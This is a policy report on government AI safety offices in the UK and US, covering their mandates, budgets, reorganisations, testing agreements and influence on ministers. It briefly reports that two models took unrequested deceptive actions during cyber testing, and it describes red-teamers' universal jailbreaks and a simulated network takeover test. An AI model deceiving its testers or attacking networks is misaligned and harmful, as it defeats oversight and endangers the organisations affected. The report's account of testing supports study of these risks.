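# AI safety offices inside government: mandate, access to power and influence on policy

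## What an AI safety office inside government is

An AI safety office is a unit within the executive branch of a government whose duties include assessing or reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks are mostly that AI systems will help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, or will act on their own in ways people cannot control. The two oldest offices, both dating from November 2023, are the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, which is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Official names vary, and some change with the government. The UK office became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super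 Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. This report calls it "the US center" under all three names.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies seven jurisdictions that had something similar by late 2024. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Araujo, Fort and Guest think the lack of powers has partly helped, since a small body that cannot fine anyone avoids much procedure and political fighting. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can exercise legal powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out. An office therefore counts as an AI safety office because of its position, where a political principal (an elected or appointed leader) can direct, fund, staff or close it. It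 doesn't need enforcement power, which is the legal authority to demand information, order changes, restrict a product or impose a fine.

That position separates it from several bodies that do similar work. An independent regulator usually has enforcement power, and the law that creates it keeps ministers out of its individual decisions. A legislature's advisory body, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), answers to lawmakers. The GAO audits federal departments for Congress, and a commerce secretary cannot cancel its inquiries. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, test models without taking orders from any minister, but they lack a government's classified information. A company's own safety team sees a model earliest and knows it best, but it answers to managers who want to sell the model. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was appealing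 to those managers in October 2026 when he urged developers to listen to their scientists' warnings of serious dangers, as Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported.

### Models, tests and agreements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, when a developer connects it to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer as an "agent". The governments at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change over time. Their capabilities advance quickly. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture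 yet* that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. An AI safety office therefore has to keep rebuilding its tests for the results to be useful.

In pre-deployment testing, testers examine a model before its public release, mostly to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them, so developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as CAISI explained in May 2026. To test the safeguards themselves, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. DSIT reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations,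 although they could still bypass the protections of every system they tested. As techUK (2024) stressed, the results are early warnings and don't certify a system as safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that this kind of evaluation leaves out the products that companies build on top of a model, through which most people use it.

A voluntary testing agreement is a contract or memorandum under which a developer lets the office test its models without being legally obliged to. The practice grew out of commitments that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the Bletchley summit to give the British institute pre-release access. In May 2026 the US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. AISI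 had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agree because they expect stronger enforcement if they refuse. Developers also benefit because the testers tell them about weaknesses. But a company that stops believing the threat of enforcement can withhold its next model from testing.

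### From a test to a decision

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. AISI was among the few users given access, according to Wiggin's *Cyber Security*, and its result reached ministers. The case is a good example of the usual path to ministers and shows how many people can block a result along the way.

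The developer decides whether the office gets access to a model. Anthropic supplied Mythos but later withheld Mythos 5.1, saying that only US organizations had it. A foreign government can also interfere. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October 2026 Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

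The office's own staff are mostly in charge of the test. They choose the tasks and can stop a run that goes wrong. In August 2026 Narayan told The Indian Express that two models had taken deceptive actions nobody had asked for during routine cyber testing, and that AISI had caught and stopped them. The office's political superiors can still stop the work indirectly, by cutting the budget or removing the director.

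An office can report its findings to officials, the developer, the public, or some of these. AISI publishes selected results and withholds proprietary and security-sensitive material. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the US center to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order. The center kept testing internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Wall Street Journal's account as carried by the Hindustan Times.

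The **parent department** is the ministry, department or agency in which the office sits. Its senior officials can hold back a result, ask for another draft, or send their superiors a summary that omits an awkward number. Written rules are the main defence against this, but a department can rewrite its own rules. According to a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department changed its scientific integrity policy in August 2026 to remove commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The letter is mainly about official statistics, but the policy covers the department's agencies, including NIST.

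Advisers control much of what reaches a minister or president, and some of them want the opposite of what the testers want. White House AI advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Even when a finding does reach the leader, he or she can choose not to act on it.

In the Mythos case, UK ministers wrote to business leaders. They cited AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had assessed before, and its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* was advice, and Anthropic still decided whether to release Mythos. Governments can sometimes do more, using powers held outside the testing office. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic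 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Discretion, an official's room to decide without a superior's approval, is therefore wide during the test and narrow almost everywhere else. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the British MP Anneliese Dodds objected in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. An office with no power to block a release could hardly have prevented this, however good its analysis.

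### Four questions to ask of any office

The first is about mandate, meaning what the office may do and what it must do. AISI's official mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test mitigations. This mission gives it no authority to issue orders. The US center's mandate has included being the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

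Offices also differ in their legal basis. An office has a statutory basis if an act of the legislature creates it or lists its duties and powers. It has an administrative basis if an executive decision alone created it, in which case a later executive decision can undo it. On 22 July 2026 the UK Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The move arguably raised the institute's standing, but the same kind of decision could have shut it. The US center was no safer as of May 2026, when lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing but had passed none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

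A law that creates an office doesn't necessarily fund it. In the United States, authorization permits spending up to a certain sum, and a separate act, appropriation, provides the money. If Congress authorizes $50 million a year for a testing center but appropriates only $10 million, the center gets $10 million. Even appropriated money may not arrive. In June 2026, two Democratic senators asked GAO to investigate the Commerce Department's handling of another NIST program, which helps small manufacturers. They alleged, in EIN Presswire's *Cantwell & Peters Seek GAO Audit*, that NIST had been withholding and delaying the program's funds since April 2025. Among the testing offices, AISI lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while the US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much.

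The last question is who hears the findings. An organization chart shows only part of this, since informal routes can matter more. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Someone who holds both posts can take a worrying result to the centre of government without waiting for a formal submission to pass through a department.

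### What counts as influence

An office has influence when its work changes what somebody else does. Praise from a minister or a large readership doesn't count. A developer might fix or delay a model. A minister might reverse a decision, or make one she would not otherwise have made. Legislators might write the office's method into law, for instance by requiring companies to run a kind of test that the office devised.

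The Mythos letter is fairly good evidence by this standard, because ministers gave the test result as a reason for acting. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had already publicized the model's abilities and restricted its release, so ministers might well have written to businesses anyway. The cautious reading is that AISI supplied the letter's numbers and some of its authority, and that its effect on the decision to write is unknown.

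Claims about developers run into a similar difficulty. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's testing with strengthening safeguards and helping companies make deployment decisions. That may well be true, since AISI works directly with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities. But the government is describing its own institute, and the companies have their own security teams and commercial reasons to fix jailbreaks. To assign credit, an outsider would need to know which flaw AISI reported, when, and what the developer changed afterwards.

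Changes to the law are better documented, though their causes can still be unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that in October 2026 Narayan promised amendments to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Those plans followed both AISI's warnings and widely reported cases of AI agents hacking real organizations.

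Much of the evidence is also secret, often for decent reasons. AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. When asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament can also struggle to get a meeting. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director in September that its July request for one had not been confirmed until that week. And when testing prevents a harm, there is no incident to cite as evidence.

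Officials who know what their minister wants may bring her only the findings that support it. To outsiders, the resulting agreement between evidence and policy looks just like influence. The evidence of influence is more convincing when a leader did something she had resisted, soon after a finding that she cited.

### Closeness to leaders and its price

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that political staff would alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could easily be right, because leaders listen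 to an office close to them and can also tell it what to test, what to publish and when to keep quiet.

Distance from the center of power also has drawbacks. The US center, a civilian unit inside a standards agency, was for a time able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. But when the White House issued a national-security memo in 2026, the section on AI threats mentioned security officials and not the center. Distance also didn't protect the center for long, because White House officials could still halt its publications. For part of that year, the center arguably had both little say in security policy and little freedom to publish.

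An office can be close to the head of government without losing an equal amount of independence. A statute could, for instance, require it to brief the head of government and to publish its results on a fixed schedule, whether or not the head of government liked them. That would make findings harder to suppress, though the leader could still ignore them.

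## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The institute began as a taskforce whose chair reported to both the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. In April 2023 Sunak's government set aside £100 million for the group to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay urging governments to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". By September the group had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Sunak turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November.

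### Away from the Prime Minister and back again

The new institute was a directorate of DSIT, which was only nine months old. Hogarth stayed on as chair, but civil servants ran the institute day to day, and its findings normally went to the technology secretary first. Formally, this was a demotion. It probably made little difference while Sunak was in office, since he had founded the institute and hosted the summit. It mattered more after Labour won the election of July 2024. The institute then had to interest a new prime minister, Keir Starmer, through the technology secretary, whose department also had to attract AI investment. Starmer made the institute's chief technology officer his AI adviser in August 2025, but this link to the prime minister depended on one person holding both jobs.

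The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, a change Andy Burnham announced two days after he replaced Starmer. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), responsibility for the institute went to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that also contains No 10. Burnham put an AI Taskforce in the same unit. It has little in common with the 2023 taskforce. Its job is to bring AI into public services and produce economic growth. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, and to Narayan, the AI minister. The announcement did not set out a comparable reporting line for the institute.

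Being at the centre of Whitehall can give an office influence over other departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, gives the example of the Government Digital Service, which modernised public websites in the 2010s partly because the Cabinet Office could pressure reluctant departments to cooperate. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and attends Cabinet without the rank of a full cabinet minister. But Ball thought it unclear how much of AI policy he would oversee. Frontier and emerging technologies went to the business department, and the government's AI incubator went to the culture department.

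Hogarth, who was still the institute's chair, criticised the reorganisation, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Matt Clifford, who had advised Starmer on AI, called it "a big mistake". Downing Street replied that technology policy works better inside the departments that run the economy. Hogarth's public criticism suggests that the chair has more freedom to speak than an ordinary official, though Burnham still went ahead.

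### What the institute cannot do

The government's 2023 founding plan stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the rules should be. No act of Parliament has since given it duties or powers. It therefore can't fine anyone, block or delay a release, or compel a developer to hand over a model.

In 2026 the US government barred foreign testers from the newest American models, and the institute had no legal right to access them. A British statute might not have helped much, at least against a company willing to keep its model out of Britain. The institute had regained access by October through negotiation, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", in the words of the release carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

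Ministers can only appeal to the companies about releases. Narayan did so in a speech on 12 October, telling developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A committee of MPs examined these gaps in the autumn. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's November report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether its systems meet them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to the models. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no power to halt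 unsafe development.

The committee proposed that a separate regulator, rather than the institute, should have the power to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. There is a decent case for this split, because a tester who can also punish a company will probably hear less from its engineers. The drawback is that the regulator would have to either build a second team of testers or rely on the institute for nearly all of its evidence. The institute would also still depend on developers' goodwill unless the law gave somebody a right to see the models. That right seems more important than which body imposes the fines, since a regulator can't do much about a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

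### A bill promised since 2024

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative programme, included a sentence about such requirements but no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would come within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day.

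Neither happened. In 2025 ministers postponed the bill in favour of a wider one that would also cover copyright, and by December 2026 Parliament had passed no law on frontier models. Kyle had promised the institute distance from ministers, but Burnham's reorganisation moved it into the Prime Minister's office.

Pressure for a law grew during the autumn of 2026. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Two months later *Guardrails for Growth* called for the next parliamentary session to include an AI Safety and Security Bill, which would also settle who is liable for harm.

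The government has mostly answered by pointing to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. That month, Narayan spoke of amending it to cover AI incidents and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the commitments were weaker than they sounded. She noted that ministers would "consider", "explore" and "look at" things, with no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services.

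Her reading has held up so far. Burnham's office returned to the bill on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) and announced one amendment, a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The bill toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures against hackers are sensible, but they don't oblige AI developers to show the institute anything. The announcement did not include a frontier AI bill.

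### Money, staff and computers

The £100 million of 2023 was start-up money, and the institute's budget is now £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, plus £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how quickly the institute may spend the money. If it were spread over three years, for example, the £120 million would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. The £500 million figure that the Prime Minister's Office gave in November is not the institute's budget, because it covers several purposes, including AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

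When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. They can test a company's model on the company's machines, but they need their own hardware to run openly available models at scale or to train small models for research. To meet that need, the government gave the institute access in 2023 to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded network of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol.

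The institute has difficulty competing with AI companies on pay. Ordinary civil-service salaries are far below what these companies offer, so the institute pays technical staff an allowance on top. Its 2025 job advertisements offered them between about £65,000 and £145,000 in total, which is generous for Whitehall but still small next to the pay of a senior researcher at a frontier company. The institute can instead offer early access to several companies' models and a chance to advise the government.

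This has been enough to attract people from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, for years its chief technology officer, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first in a policy role and later as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Such people know how the companies work and which questions to ask them. But a tester who hopes to return to a company may go easy on its models, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because the institute keeps many of its results confidential.

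### From Safety to Security

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the word "security" reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle presented the change as part of the government's plan for growth and insisted that the institute's work would stay the same.

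Those two messages are a little hard to reconcile. The institute's 2023 founding plan said it would evaluate the effects of AI on society, so ruling out bias narrowed its mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned about this and thought it would leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The timing also made critics suspicious. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Donald Trump's new administration was openly hostile to talk of AI safety. Hogarth defended the change by saying that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

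Hogarth's account fits what the institute did next on severe risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, a core safety topic. It also kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems. So the institute seems to have dropped its work on bias and very little else when it was renamed, and the new name may even have protected the rest of its work.

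### The Mythos test

Ministers cited the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, when they wrote to business leaders about cyber threats. In the simpler of the evaluation's two types of test, the model had to solve self-contained hacking problems with known answers. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025.

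The second test was more realistic. The institute built a simulated corporate network and asked Mythos to go from a first look around to full control, which took 32 steps. The testers thought this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

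The institute itself acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The test is good evidence that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had a foothold, but it doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. The comparison between models is more robust because they all faced the same undefended network.

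It isn't possible to show how many businesses, if any, patched their systems because of the ministers' letter. The institute's influence on the government's own defences is also uncertain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, officials have used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, and a central monitoring service has helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. But the flaws were found in hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and officials had plenty of reasons besides the institute's work to worry about hacking. The institute's clearest new role is in a plan that Narayan announced in October. It is to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, which would take it some way beyond testing.

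### Advisers who moved between the institute and Downing Street

Several people have worked both in Downing Street and for the institute or the taskforce before it. Clifford helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and sat on the 2023 taskforce's advisory board before he became Starmer's adviser. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Leung replaced him when he left at the end of July 2025. She kept her job at the institute, split her time between the two roles, and reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

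For about a year, someone who had helped to run the tests could explain them to Starmer in person. But her brief at No 10 was much wider than safety. The government wanted her to help the country "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects. When she left, Narayan credited her with building the institute, and also with an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine and with AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. An adviser with this brief has to weigh the institute's warnings against growth before the Prime Minister hears them. That could soften the warnings, or it could make them more credible to him because they come from someone who also wants the technology to succeed. It's hard to tell which happened, because little private advice is recorded.

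Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Her new posts at the institute and the AI Taskforce maintain a connection, though a weaker one. The Cabinet Office said at the time that it would name a new adviser to the Prime Minister in due course. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser who had worked on AI for Sunak in Downing Street and presumably had a good idea of what a prime minister will read, was one of the institute's two directors by November.

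### The letter of November 2026

De Zoete and his fellow director, Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November, and No 10 published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. (The institute's web page for the letter still placed the institute inside DSIT, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier.) Unlike the Mythos evaluation, the four-page letter gives a judgement about where AI is heading. The directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process will go, including whether AI might build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they also told Burnham that current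 safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of it aloud on the Monday to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. One of the MPs who questioned him published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham said the institute had concluded that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a belief the directors described as highly uncertain. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness by developers about risks, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute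 is to publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the Mythos case. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Burnham had said little about AI when he took office in July. The remit he gave his AI Taskforce covered only growth and public services. By November he was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", and he told the MPs that the institute was among those who had prompted his intervention.

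The institute's letter was one of several influences on Burnham. He had already said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda. The day before the letter arrived, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he said that people in the companies had told him intervention was needed. A cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter reached No 10 on a Sunday, in time for a hearing on Monday, so it was probably part of the preparation for a speech that Burnham already meant to give. The institute had been talking to him over the preceding days, and its influence may well have come from those conversations, which nobody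 outside can examine. The letter gave him a public authority to cite and, perhaps, the confidence to go further than he otherwise would have.

Liam Byrne, whose committee had produced *Guardrails for Growth* two weeks earlier, then said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the labs would really accept the four principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the labs directly and that even they were becoming worried. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs, but he announced no law that would require companies to let them in.

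## The US center at the Commerce Department: creation, money and leadership

The US center started much further from the head of government than the British taskforce. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, took part in the Bletchley summit, and her department announced the institute on the summit's first day, 1 November 2023. She put it inside NIST, an agency whose scientists and engineers develop measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly follow NIST's standards because they find them useful or their customers expect it. Neither NIST nor the center can license an AI model or fine its maker. Formally, a worrying test result goes to the director of NIST and then to the commerce secretary before it reaches the president.

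The center's legal basis consists of two executive decisions. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department a list of duties but did not create an institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) then announced that it would establish one, through NIST, to support those duties. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the department's decision still stood, so the institute stayed open. But Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it with another departmental decision.

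### The testing agreements

The center sees unreleased American models only because developers have agreed to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The center later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of companies to five.

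Under these agreements, the center gets early access to models, sometimes with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. In return, the center tells developers about the weaknesses it finds. It can also draw on defense and intelligence agencies for expertise that a company would struggle to get from a private evaluator.

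Anthropic also benefited from the arrangement in June 2026. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on the company's newest models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, and lifted them two to three weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). This is a company's summary of a government finding, so it deserves some caution. It's also unclear how much the test influenced Lutnick, who said only that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

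Still, the case suggests a strong reason for developers to sign voluntary agreements with the department. Lutnick is in charge of both the center and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. A developer with a good result from the center can show it to the official who can cut off its foreign customers.

Developers also seem to value the center for its own sake. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may well want a more competent tester. It may also prefer a federal tester with no power to punish it over a regulator.

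### What changed when "safety" left the name

In May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Lutnick announced the new name in June, it no longer included "safety". He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

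The table compares the founding tasks with the six that Lutnick set out in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The founding tasks come from the department's 2023 announcement, except those on discrimination and privacy, which come from the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), published the same day.

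| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Develop guidelines on security; help industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; give researchers places to test for emerging risks | Sign voluntary agreements; lead unclassified tests for national-security risks |
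| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Discrimination and privacy | Reduce algorithmic discrimination; support AI that preserves privacy | No task |
| Rival countries' models | No task | Compare them with US models, track their adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Partners at home | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry first; also defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
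| Other countries | Align work with allied institutes, including the British one | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; seek US dominance of international standards |

Model testing and standards work survived. Lutnick told the center to focus its testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An official in 2025 could have read this as an instruction to leave out loss of control over AI systems, since the evidence for that risk came mainly from experiments. That reading became harder to defend in 2026, after AI agents broke into real organizations. The words "such as" also leave the center some room to decide which other risks count.

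The center's output since then suggests that it has used this latitude to keep working on safety. A NIST publication list shows that it has continued joint work with the British institute under the CAISI name, despite the hostile language about foreign regulation. In autumn 2026 NIST published the center's guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and evaluate models, which is safety work by any ordinary definition. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had expected something similar, describing the 2025 change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

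He was right about the testing, but the change ended the center's work on discrimination, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content. The British institute also gave up its work on bias when it changed its name. The American revision went further by adding a commercial and diplomatic task that has little to do with risk. An office that must defend US companies against foreign rules will find it awkward to publish a result that foreign regulators could use against those companies.

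The day after the Bletchley announcement, NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join an AI Safety Consortium that would help the institute develop its tests. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from this group's name, making it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and gave it new goals of innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). However, all six of its task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

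The next name change was mostly cosmetic. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. For now the new term covers the same systems as the legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to rewrite old contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order therefore did not extend the center's work to new kinds of systems or give anyone a reason to reopen the testing agreements.

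CAISI then became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in the same order as the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff" rather than specifically with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### Ten million dollars a year

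Congress has funded the center without passing a law to establish it. The spending law for fiscal 2024, the budget year that ended in September 2024, let NIST use up to $10 million for the new institute. A stopgap law largely continued existing spending levels through fiscal 2025, and the limit for fiscal 2026 was again $10 million.

The center had no testing agreements when Congress first set the ceiling, but by May 2026 it had agreements with five companies and orders to assess Chinese models. Over the same period, inflation reduced what $10 million could buy. The Associated Press compared the sum with the British institute's budget, which is about eight times as large, although most leading developers are American.

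The AP called the center "tiny" and reported that people had left, but gave no headcount. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the center's $10 million would cover at most about 40 people, fewer than half the British institute's technical staff. The actual number could be slightly higher if other agencies lend staff, or much lower once the center has paid for computing from the same budget.

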